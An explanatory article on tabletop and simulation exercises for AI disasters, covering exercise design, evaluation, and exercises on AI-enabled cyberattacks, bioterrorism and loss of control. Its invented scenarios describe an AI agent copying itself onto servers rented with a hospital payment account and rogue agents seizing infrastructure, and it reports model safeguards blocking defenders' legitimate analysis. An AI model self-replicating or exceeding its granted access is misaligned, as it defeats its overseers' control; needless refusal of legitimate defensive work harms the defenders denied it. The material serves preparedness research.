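# Tabletop and simulation exercises for AI catastrophes, and whether they improve preparedness

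## What is a crisis exercise, and what would count as success?

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency. People take roles in a fictional disaster, decide what they would do, and afterwards review how their decisions worked out. Hospitals, armies and fire services have run such exercises for decades. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now run them for disasters that AI systems might cause, or might help people to cause. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US doctrine maintained by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines an exercise as an event or activity, "delivered through discussion or action", for developing, assessing or validating plans, policies, procedures and capabilities. The same exercise can be good for developing a plan but bad for validating one, so it is hard to say whether exercises work without knowing what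 each one was for.

### Talking, doing and playing

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through how they would respond to a fictional crisis, and a facilitator keeps them on the subject. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* describes a basic version, in which the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, and an advanced one, in which scripted messages keep changing the situation. Participants are under little pressure, and the facilitator can skip from the first hour of the crisis to the third week.

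In an operations-based exercise, people carry out all or part of their tasks. A drill practises one function inside one organisation. In a functional exercise, the people who direct a response work in real time, but the movement of crews and equipment is usually simulated. *Seven emergency preparedness exercises for health agencies*, a guide from ASTHO, the association of US state health officials, describes functional exercises as excluding "boots on the ground". A full-scale exercise moves real people and equipment, usually from several organisations at once.

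More realistic exercises cost more, so the English health service schedules a tabletop for its hospitals every year but a major live exercise only every three years. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites that schedule, along with earlier findings that practice under pressure exposed errors which discussion had missed. Those findings are a reason for caution about AI exercises, because RAND, the American research institute behind the largest published series, relies on two-hour tabletops.

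A wargame has opposing players whose decisions change what happens next. A "serious game" is any game designed to teach, train or investigate, so a wargame for staff officers is also a serious game. FEMA classifies games as discussion-based exercises because players don't move real resources.

| Type | What people do | What it might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a response | Ministers' advisers discuss who leads after an AI-assisted attack on a port |
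| Drill | Perform one function | An engineer revokes an AI agent's passwords against the clock |
| Functional exercise | Coordinate in real time, with imaginary crews and equipment | A company and a ministry exchange real calls about a runaway agent, but nobody touches live servers |
| Full-scale exercise | Carry out the response with real people and equipment | Engineers shut down a test cluster while hospital wards switch to paper |
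| Wargame | Make moves against opponents | One team plays criminals with a stolen model, another the defenders |
| Serious game | Play in order to learn or investigate | Students play rival laboratories and split a budget between speed and safety |

### From map tables to AI

In the 1820s, Prussian officers fought imaginary battles on maps, with dice and an umpire. During the Cold War, RAND and others extended wargames to cover political decisions as well as military ones. RAND's *A Political-Military Game of Protracted Conventional War in Europe* (1990) describes a 1987 game about a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact set in 1993. By 1993 the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and the new worry was the spread of nuclear weapons, which RAND devised the Day After method to address. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes how groups of six to twelve people acted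 as advisers to the US president. They first faced "the Day Of", when some critical change upset the nuclear status quo, and then "the Day After", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back months or years to "the Day Before" and asked what policies would have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. Each step ended with a decision memo to the president. More than 200 officials, congressional staff, officers, journalists and analysts took part, across four scenarios.

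The method was easy to reuse because only the scenario needed changing. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes how RAND used it for cyberattacks in 1995, in six runs built around a conflict with Iran. Biological attack was the main subject in the following decade. In Dark Winter (2001), former senior officials played a National Security Council facing smallpox, and in Atlantic Storm (2005), players acting as heads of government faced a similar problem. AI exercises borrow from both the cyber and the biological exercises. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of a shortened Day After format in about a year, and one of RAND's AI scenarios, discussed in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), is about a biological crisis.

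### One incident from start to finish

An invented example shows the parts of an exercise. A company sells hospitals an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, to manage their beds. In the scenario, the company's staff find copies of the agent one Saturday night, running on rented servers that nobody at the company ordered. Ten people from the company, the hospitals, the police and the health ministry spend three hours working through this as an advanced tabletop.

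The planners set objectives before they write the scenario. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* gives a model objective in which city staff put out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it. For the runaway copies, the planners might write that, within 45 minutes of the first report, the players should identify and reach the person with authority to shut the agent down everywhere. An objective such as "raise awareness of AI risk" would give an evaluator nothing to observe.

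The planners then write a scenario, which has to be plausible and hard enough to put the objective at risk. They also fix a set of facts that stay constant whatever the players believe. The most important fact here is who started the copies. In one version, a criminal started them after stealing an employee's password. In another, the agent started them itself on servers it rented with a payment account the hospitals had given it. The first log entries look the same in both versions.

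Most participants are players, who take roles close to their real jobs. A facilitator runs the discussion, an evaluator records who decided what and when, and a controller plays everyone who is absent, such as the cloud provider and the press.

The controller advances the scenario with injects, which are pieces of new information. At 21:10 the cloud provider reports that the payment came from a hospital's account, and at 21:30 a journalist calls. The planners' list gives each inject a time, a sender, a recipient, an expected response and the objective it serves. They also hold one inject in reserve. If nobody has asked who can order a shutdown, the company's chief executive will phone to ask whether anyone has authorised one.

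Suppose the players cancel every password the agent holds. Someone now has to decide what happens as a result, which is called adjudication. A facilitator can follow a script, roll dice, ask an expert or run software. In this case the facilitator rules that the hospital copies stop within minutes and the wards lose their bed lists, while the copies on the rented servers keep running because they have their own passwords. If the facilitator had ruled that the shutdown worked everywhere, the players would have finished the exercise satisfied with their plan. Adjudicators can use measurements of how gas spreads to judge a chemical spill, but they have far less evidence about escaped agents, so even a confident ruling may be little more than a guess.

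The debrief takes place immediately after the exercise, while memories are fresh. Players discuss what went well and badly, then the facilitator, controller and evaluator compare notes. The evaluator checks what happened against what the plan required and keeps asking why they differed. For example, the players might have taken 70 minutes to find the right person because the contracts let each hospital veto a shutdown. The after-action report would record the delay and its cause, and the accompanying improvement plan would assign someone to rewrite the contracts by a set date.

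### Malicious use and loss of control

The kind of disaster depends on the hidden fact. If a criminal started the copies, it is malicious use, meaning that people are deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. If the agent started them and nobody can adequately constrain it any longer, it is loss of control. RAND has run exercises on both kinds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* concerns criminals who exploit a fictional model for cyberattacks, while *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers a loss-of-control crisis.

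Players need to know whether they face a criminal or an AI agent because the sensible response differs. Police can trace a criminal, and the company can cut off the criminal's account. With an agent, there may be nobody to arrest, and any defensive tool that runs on the same model becomes suspect. Organizers can also withhold the answer and time how long the players take to ask.

### Four purposes and four tests

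Organisers run exercises to train people, test a plan, discover problems that nobody had thought of, and persuade decision-makers. Many want to do all four at once. According to the US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015), the college's strategic wargames support education, research and outreach, and also inform the army's most senior leaders. But an exercise that succeeds at one of these aims can look like a failure at another.

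Training succeeds if people do the job better afterwards than they would have without it. The fair test is to give them a crisis they have not seen before, preferably some months later, and compare them with a group that never did the exercise. A facilitator who is training people should help them, stop to explain, and let them try again.

That same help ruins a test of a plan. If the facilitator hints that participants should check the contracts, nobody learns that the plan omits them. A plan test succeeds if it would have exposed a bad plan, so a run full of failures may be an excellent result, while a smooth run could mean either that the plan is good or that the scenario was too easy. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency used its Cyber Europe exercise in June 2026 to test the Union's updated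 crisis plan for the first time, with more than 5,000 participants and simulated attacks on rail and shipping. The useful measure of that test would be how many faults it exposed in the plan and how many were then fixed, rather than how many people took part.

The original Day After exercises were designed for discovery, and Millot and colleagues call them "fundamentally exploratory". The RAND team had considered cheaper and simpler methods. They rejected a literature review because it would cover only the few people who publish, and interviews because they would take too long. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power, partly because each game might unfold differently and they could not then compare different groups' proposals. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim that their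 findings had statistical weight. An exercise of this kind succeeds if it reveals real problems that people would otherwise have missed. If several groups independently raise the same problem, that is some evidence that the problem is real, but it is weaker than it looks because they all worked from the same scenario.

Exercises seem to be good at persuading people, though this is perhaps the purpose organisers are least likely to admit to. Players in the 1995 cyberattack series took the threat "far more seriously the more they learned" and argued about it, according to Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*. The RAND team noticed the same change in themselves. They may all have been learning the truth, but several hours inside a vivid disaster would probably alarm people about an exaggerated threat too, so a change of mind doesn't by itself show that the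 threat is as serious as players came to believe. An organiser who wants to persuade can count the decisions and budgets that changed afterwards, but needs evidence from outside the exercise to tell whether they changed for good reasons.

Exercises can also have other purposes. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) proposes tabletop exercises as a way to build trust between rival states, and these would succeed if the rivals misread each other less. Organisers can best help others judge an exercise by stating its purpose in advance. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) does this for a wargame with NATO defence attachés about an Arctic crisis. The wargame was an analytic test of whether an AI system could credibly play a hostile state, not training, so how much the attachés learned is not a fair measure of its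 success.

### Ready people and ready institutions

All four purposes are supposed to serve preparedness, the ability to respond well to an emergency. Players may feel more prepared than they are after an easy exercise, or less prepared than they are after a hard one.

It also matters whether an exercise prepares individuals, their organisation or both. Skryabina and colleagues describe exercises as having a dual value, because individuals learn the plans by practising them and organisations find gaps in their planning, training and resources. One can happen without the other. In the invented incident, the ministry's duty officer now knows whom to call, but if she changes jobs and nobody has written the number down, the ministry loses that knowledge. Or the ministry may have an excellent playbook, a response plan that says who does what, which the new duty officer has never opened. Some of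 what an institution needs can't be learned in an exercise. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call for better protection of model weights, the files that hold a trained AI system. An exercise can show that the protection is weak, but engineers still have to strengthen it.

### The Kirkpatrick levels

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American scholar of workplace training, proposed four levels at which to judge a course, and researchers on emergency exercises have adopted them. For the bed-management agent they might look like this:

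1. Reaction: the players give the exercise 4.6 out of 5 and would recommend it to colleagues.
2. Learning: a week later they can explain who may order a shutdown, and why cancelling the hospitals' passwords leaves other copies running.
3. Behaviour: when a real but minor alert comes in six months later, the duty officer rings the cloud provider within minutes, which she would not have done before.
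4. Results: the hospitals and the company contain real incidents sooner, and fewer wards lose their systems.

There is much less evidence for the outcomes at the bottom of that list. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tabletops for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. Ten studies measured reaction and ten measured learning, but only two measured behaviour and three measured results. (One study could count at several levels.) The review also added a level between learning and behaviour, "applied learning", for the eight studies that scored how people performed during the exercise itself, since performing well in an exercise demonstrates more than knowing the answer but less than performing well in a real emergency.

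A high score at level 1 gives little reason to expect good results at level 4. People fill in the form minutes after the exercise ends, when they can judge only whether the facilitator was good, the story gripping and the company interesting. An exercise that exposes a serious failing may be much less pleasant than one that lets everybody succeed. Each later step can also fail separately. Players can enjoy themselves and learn nothing, or learn the procedure and forget it by the time they need it. The duty officer can do everything right and still fail because the contracts never changed. Skryabina and colleagues point out that health services identify the same lessons again and again, from both exercises and real disasters, which suggests that the failure often happens after people have learned the lesson, when the organisation needs to act on it.

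Level 4 is also the hardest to observe. Mass-casualty attacks are rare, and evaluators can't wait for an AI catastrophe to find out whether an exercise worked, so they will mostly have to rely on small incidents and surprise drills. Kirkpatrick also designed the four levels for training, so they can undervalue an exercise meant to test a plan. An exercise that ten experts disliked and learned nothing from would score badly at levels 1 and 2, but it would still be a good exercise if they found the veto clause in the contracts and the lawyers then removed it.

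## How are attacks carried out with AI rehearsed?

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the US government's civilian cyberdefence, ran the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 people met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They worked through a security incident in a system that used AI and practised sharing information about it. The participants CISA lists include OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and Palo Alto Networks, as well as the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense.

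In that scenario the AI system was the target rather than the attacker's tool. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that companies and officials used the three-module exercise to work out what makes an incident AI-related, what information they need to share and how they should work together. Clayton Romans, a senior official in the CISA partnership that ran it, spoke of establishing a "lexicon" with companies new to the field. Shared terms matter because a company can't promptly report an AI incident if it and the government disagree about what one is.

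The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* begin with verbs such as "explore", "examine" and "assess", and none sets a time limit or a standard that the players could fail to meet. So the first exercise was better suited to finding problems than to testing a plan. CISA later held a second exercise, with companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, to test its draft playbook for AI incidents. The most concrete benefit reported from the first exercise was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies when something goes wrong, and the companies learned whom to contact in government, as Romans explains in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. More than 50 people shared four hours, which left each less than five minutes to speak on average, so they probably practised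 little else.

Other organisers have since brought in different responders and made the attacker harder to identify. In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, worked with Fairfax County, Virginia, to explore how existing AI tools could disrupt 9-1-1 emergency services, from delayed responses to prolonged shutdowns. *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes an exercise for the February 2025 AI Action Summit. It begins with a hidden phase before the players arrive. Opportunistic attackers then strike, followed by a state-sponsored attacker, so players who catch the first group could easily think they had finished. Huang (2026), in *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime*, draws on an October 2025 tabletop in Singapore to examine the same problem of attribution and the related danger of escalation. A government that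 mistakes a criminal gang for a foreign intelligence service may retaliate against the wrong target.

### The FlowGPT exercises

In the fullest published rehearsal of AI-assisted cybercrime, senior officials played the cabinet members who made the decisions. RAND Europe ran the exercise once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies advanced AI) and Mila (a research institute in Quebec). Each session had 15 to 20 officials and two turns, and used the Day After method. RAND published the findings in July 2026.

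The cabinet's country has publicly backed and funded a national AI champion, the developer of a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT. Criminals are now using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government could press the developer to close suspicious accounts, tighten the model's safeguards or hand over records, and it could threaten to withdraw its funding. But the players found this leverage awkward to use. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to govern its own champion, and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset. The players also had no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks, so they had to rely on whatever assessments the developer volunteered.

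In the second turn, a competitor releases a model that is just as capable but has few safeguards. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Criminals don't need an account that a company could close, and nobody can recall the copies. Any concession the cabinet has won from FlowGPT's developer becomes much less useful, since the criminals can switch to the new model.

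This design is good because it separates the responses that depend on a cooperative developer from those that work without one. If the exercise had stopped after the first turn, officials might have concluded that a firm call to the company was most of what they needed to do.

The players spent much of the discussion debating when the attacks became fast and large enough to be a national crisis instead of a routine operational matter, which took up time they could have spent responding. They considered whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Their ideas for protecting critical infrastructure included restricting access to the model and staging simulated attacks on vulnerable systems. They also discussed how to use the attention and money that a crisis attracts to pay for lasting preparations.

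The officials identified six priorities. The first two columns below summarise RAND's account, and the third is an inference from how open-weight models work.

| What officials asked for | What happened without it | Would it help against the open-weight rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis | Players debated what they were facing | Yes, if the trigger is the damage and not the model |
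| Reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are | Agencies couldn't decide what to protect first | Yes |
| Independent experts who can evaluate AI models | Government relied on the developer's own account | Yes, and access is easier because anyone can download the model |
| Specific, practical messages for the most exposed organisations | Broad warnings and silence were both less useful | Yes |
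| International arrangements that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow | Partly, since allies can coordinate defences but can't recall copies |
| Regular information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage | Government knew only what the developer chose to share | Very little, since the developer can't see who runs the copies |

The officials' request for independent assessors is weaker evidence than some of their other requests, because the organisers wrote a scenario in which nobody could independently assess FlowGPT. The argument over thresholds is more informative, because the scenario didn't require three groups of experienced officials to spend their time on a definition. A simple remedy would be to agree on the definition beforehand.

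Real events support the request for assessors better than the exercise does. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how governments obtained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute received the model and published an evaluation of its performance in simulated cyberattacks, while the EU was offered access only after talks. In both cases, the developer decided who got access. A ministry could therefore hire excellent evaluators and still have no model for them to test, unless it had arranged access beforehand.

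Restricting access, one of the protective measures that the players considered, can also hurt defenders. War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and foreign policy, recounts an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, in hours rather than the usual days. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the analysis required submitting the attackers' commands and code, and the models' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked these requests. The staff then used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. A future version of the FlowGPT exercise could include this problem as an inject. An hour after the cabinet orders tighter safeguards, the national cyberdefence team would report that its tools had stopped working.

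The idea of using a crisis to build something lasting also has supporters outside the exercise. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI crisis could lead to global coordination, and how to prepare for one. Preparation matters because officials in the middle of a disaster will probably use whatever proposal is already written.

### Biological attack

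In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, and the Munich Security Conference, a forum on international security policy, held a tabletop exercise about a pandemic that terrorists had started with the help of AI. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which had 14 participants and three stages, called "moves". In the first move, an outbreak in the fictional country of Ankovia has spread to 12 other countries, and the virus shows signs of engineering. In the second, a month later, investigators identify the culprits as an extremist group that had posed as a biotechnology start-up and used AI design tools. By the third, a year after that, more than 60 million people have died. The participants are now members of an international commission of inquiry and have to recommend ways to prevent another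 attack.

Participants could not reduce the number of deaths, which came from an epidemiological model and reached 60,206,021 by August 2027 in the scenario. That figure is far less exact than it looks, because it depends on assumptions such as the absence of any vaccine until day 400. Participants practiced making policy after a disaster, much as they would in RAND's "Day Before" step, but did not practice running a pandemic response.

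The commission judged six kinds of measure by how well they would work, how feasible they were and how much they would hold back useful science. The best rated was managed access, in which developers check who users are and what they are working on before letting them use the most powerful biological tools, with stricter checks as the risk rises. Participants rated it moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to slow research if developers did it properly. They also liked incentives, such as grants that depend on following biosecurity rules. Software that screens a tool's designs for dangerous ones seemed valuable but immature, and one participant said current versions "aren't very good". Codes of conduct would be easy to introduce, but several people doubted that they would deter a determined attacker. Participants disagreed sharply about punishments and sanctions.

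Controls on the data used to train biological AI models were rated lowest, and most participants wanted to reject them or explore them only in very limited contexts. Their main objection was that huge amounts of biological data are already public. But the proposal covered only data that weren't yet public or didn't yet exist, and Severance and colleagues acknowledge that the group hardly discussed those. So the low rating mostly reflects participants' views of a different proposal. A second group, or a facilitator with the definition to hand, might have caught this mistake.

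The participants found the scenario plausible and agreed that AI is lowering the scientific barriers to biological weapons, and none favoured a wait-and-see approach. However, some argued that AI can't remove certain obstacles, including the need for specialised materials and equipment and for practical skills that people learn only in the lab. One participant added that states have little need for AI because they can already hire experts. The scenario couldn't settle the disagreement because the fictional terrorists already had trained virologists and plenty of money. If the scenario is plausible, it shows how AI might help capable people do more harm, but it doesn't show whether AI could make amateurs dangerous.

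It also matters who took part. The group agreed that the developers of biological AI models should lead in setting safety norms, and several people cited the makers of synthetic DNA, who set voluntary standards for screening orders, as an example to follow. Two of the 14 participants worked for a DNA maker, Twist Bioscience, and none worked for a leading AI developer. The group may well be right about self-governance, but the people it wanted to take the lead weren't there to say whether they would. Severance and colleagues wrote the final recommendations and note that participants don't necessarily share them. One recommendation calls for a global platform on AI and biology and gives NTI's own forum as an example.

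RAND's Viral Uplift exercises covered a similar danger with more people and more runs, which Shenk and colleagues put at 119 participants across ten runs. In this scenario, the pandemic starts by accident when an AI-generated virus escapes, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Viral Uplift is part of a series that Girven says has nine scenarios, including the loss-of-control crisis that Smith and colleagues covered.

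The players' advice depended on a few judgements about the threat. Some thought AI would merely multiply what biological attackers could already do, while others thought it would change the problem altogether. They also disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups of people. A government that regards AI as one aid among many has less reason to restrict the models and more reason to watch those groups. The players also had to judge when to escalate, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

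RAND's players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, whereas the Munich group preferred managed access. These results are compatible because the groups faced different problems. The Munich group was choosing among ways to stop people misusing biological design tools, so surveillance wasn't among the options it rated. RAND's players faced a virus that was already spreading and rivals who were trying to copy it, so they naturally wanted to know where it was. A government that ran only one of these exercises might mistake the best response to that scenario for the most important thing to do overall.

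### Rehearsing the backlash

AI companies also run exercises, though apparently not always about the attack itself. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios article of 9 October, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately gaming out how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

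According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats, with more power after the midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI. The planners try to find worst cases, but they focus mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. This could refer to practising how to contain an attack, how to handle the hearings afterwards, or both. Anthropic declined to comment.

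Harm-reduction rehearsals and political rehearsals prepare a company for different things. If the company stopped an attack and the public never heard of it, practice at detecting misuse, closing accounts and warning victims would have been useful, but a rehearsal of congressional testimony would have been wasted. An evaluator would also measure different things. For harm reduction, they could time how long the company took to cut off the attackers and get a usable warning to the hospitals or banks being targeted. A political rehearsal succeeds if the company keeps its influence and its freedom to operate, which could happen even if the attack lasted for days.

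The two kinds of work overlap. A congressional aide who already understands why nobody can switch off an open-weight model will probably help write a better emergency law. But the two can conflict in the first few hours of an incident. Suppose a company's security team finds that criminals can reliably bypass its model's safeguards. The team may want to tell competitors and the government at once so that they can block the same method, while the lawyers and policy staff may want to wait until they know how much the company is to blame. An exercise for policy staff alone would not reveal that disagreement.

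An exercise about reducing harm should still include politics. The FlowGPT players' reluctance to act against a champion they had funded was one of the more useful findings from those sessions, because the same reluctance could delay a real response. The organisers treated it as an obstacle to dealing with the attack. A company could look for similar obstacles by putting its chief executive and security engineers in one room and having the evaluator note each time worry about reputation delayed a warning.

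The exercise would also need outsiders. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help find places to sell the data. Anthropic probably saw only that last step. An exercise based on the case would have to include the banks and the police, and ideally a rival developer, before anybody could practise working out the whole attack.

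### How much of a scenario to publish

CISA at first withheld the content of its three modules, which Axios describes as standard practice for tabletops, but later put the first scenario online. ANSSI's briefing for facilitators is now public, though its pages are marked "Do not distribute to the players".

Publishing a scenario lets other organisations reuse it instead of paying for a new one, and lets specialists point out where it is unrealistic. It also shows readers what the players were told. Readers need this to judge whether a conclusion, such as the request for independent evaluators in the FlowGPT sessions, came from the players or from the script.

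A realistic attack plan could help an attacker. How much technical detail an exercise needs depends on who is playing. A minister needs to know what has stopped working, how many people it affects and how sure anyone is about the cause. "Attackers have disabled the pumps at two waterworks" gives a cabinet enough to discuss for an hour. Engineers practising how to find and remove an intruder need much more, but organisers can keep that material in a restricted annex or build the attack on a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed. Most biological dangers have no equivalent fix, so a biological scenario should leave out more. Readers can follow the whole Munich argument about managed access without knowing how the virus was made. But the model's assumptions about vaccines and ventilators are worth publishing because they let outsiders check the death toll.

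A scenario that is too sketchy to be dangerous now may become dangerous later. Participants in Munich pictured a near future in which a user describes a goal to a language model, which then directs biological design tools and robotic laboratories with little human involvement. If that happens, people without expertise could start from an outline that was once useful only with an expert's help, and organisers would have reason to review scenarios they published years earlier.

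After-action reports carry a separate risk because they describe the weaknesses of real organisations. RAND's summary of the FlowGPT exercises reports that agencies didn't know how exposed their systems were, but it doesn't name a country or a system. A participating government would want the details, and could reasonably keep them private until it had fixed the worst weaknesses. Publication also spoils an exercise for later players. Anyone who knows that an open-weight rival is coming will play the first turn of FlowGPT differently, so a team reusing the scenario should change the surprise.

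People can also mistake a published exercise for a forecast or a plan. Clade X was a 2018 tabletop in which prominent Americans played government leaders facing a pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's page for *Clade X* now opens with a notice that the scenario and the inputs to its modelling were fictional. NTI has had to explain that the scenario for the biological exercise it held in Munich in February 2020 dated from 2019 and wasn't about COVID-19. If an AI company published a scenario about an attack on banks a month before a real one, it would attract the same suspicion. A date and a plain statement that the events are invented won't persuade everybody, but they are easy to add.

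## How is loss of control over an AI system rehearsed?

In the FlowGPT exercises, criminals use an AI model to carry out attacks. In Robot Insurgency, another RAND exercise, the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, though the players don't learn this until the second half. Smith and colleagues reported in October 2025 on four runs of Robot Insurgency that RAND held over two months beginning that spring.

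The exercise takes two hours and players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who convenes the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it.

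### The two turns

At the start of turn 1, an expert briefs the committee on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks are under way around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss the likely culprits, military options against states that might be involved, and whether to shut down digital systems in case AI agents are spreading through them.

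Turn 2 takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator then asks them to review the advice they gave in turn 1. Some groups also went back to the time before the crisis, as in the original Day After exercises, and discussed what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

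RAND wrote the scenario in advance, so a group that isolated the right data centres in turn 1 would still face the same agents in turn 2.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between runs. The fourth had 11 officials and no analysts, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. This variety is useful because any concern raised in all four runs occurred to quite different groups of people. But conclusions about how officials would behave rest largely on one two-hour meeting. RAND also sought officials who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, whereas a real committee might include several people who had given it very little thought.

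### Why the culprit matters so much

The players wanted very different responses depending on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The US government would struggle to get that help while mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait.

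Smith and colleagues present the need for fast attribution as a main finding, but the exercise was bound to produce some version of it, because the scenario hid the attacker's identity and RAND invited players to consider attribution. The conflict between the responses is more informative. Players thought that a wrong guess about the cause could rule out the right response, whereas in many emergencies responders can start before they know the cause because the first day's work is much the same.

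They therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, which the RAND team calls "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Some of these actions could still do harm, since isolating a data centre that turned out to be clean would disrupt any hospital that relied on it. The president would also still have to decide what to say to Beijing.

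The script also makes attribution easier than it might be in reality, because players receive confirmation after a week. Real investigators might stay unsure for months or change their minds. Even after learning that AI agents had carried out the attack, the players wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether their release was an accident. If a Chinese laboratory had lost control of them, for instance, China would be both the source of the problem and a necessary partner in solving it. A harder version could give players a confident attribution to China in turn 1 and withdraw it in turn 2, which would show whether they had chosen responses they could reverse.

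### What the players wanted

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that would have helped. The table combines those that overlap.

| What players wanted | Purpose | Runs in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure, arranged with the companies involved | Stop infected systems without switching everything off | All four |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Identify the attacker and find countermeasures | All four |
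| Ways to attack the rogue agents | Anything from isolating a data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons | All four |
| Backup systems for critical infrastructure | Restore finance, food and health care | All four |
| A back channel to China, and plans for rapid diplomacy | Coordinate against agents that cross borders | All four |
| A plan for continuing AI development during an attack | Build AI tools for cyberdefence | All four |
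| A plan for communicating with the public | Prevent panic and tell people how to help | Two |
| Secure communications | Keep talking if the agents have compromised ordinary networks | One |
| Ways to deter hostile states | Stop them from exploiting the crisis | Not given |
| Rules of engagement for AI agents | Decide in advance how to respond to a new kind of threat | Not given |

How often the groups raised a need is a poor guide to its importance. All four recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to arrange it. Without secure communications, several other items on the list would also be much harder to use.

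Some of the wishes were also vague. Players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Lacking a better list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since a command sent over a network might not work on an infected machine. But many companies would have to cooperate, including some abroad, and two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about what civilians should be asked to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

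The list includes capabilities and playbooks that players asked for, as well as those that RAND's notetakers thought the discussion implied. This is a reasonable way to look for ideas, since players in a crisis don't make clear recommendations. But a reader can't tell which items a former deputy secretary asked for and which an analyst inferred afterwards from the notes.

### Better prepared, or just better informed?

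RAND ran the exercise to learn which issues, capabilities and playbooks matter. It didn't report testing what the 17 officials knew before and after playing, comparing them with people who hadn't played, or checking later whether they had changed anything at work. The officials may have learned a great deal, but the results don't show whether they became better prepared.

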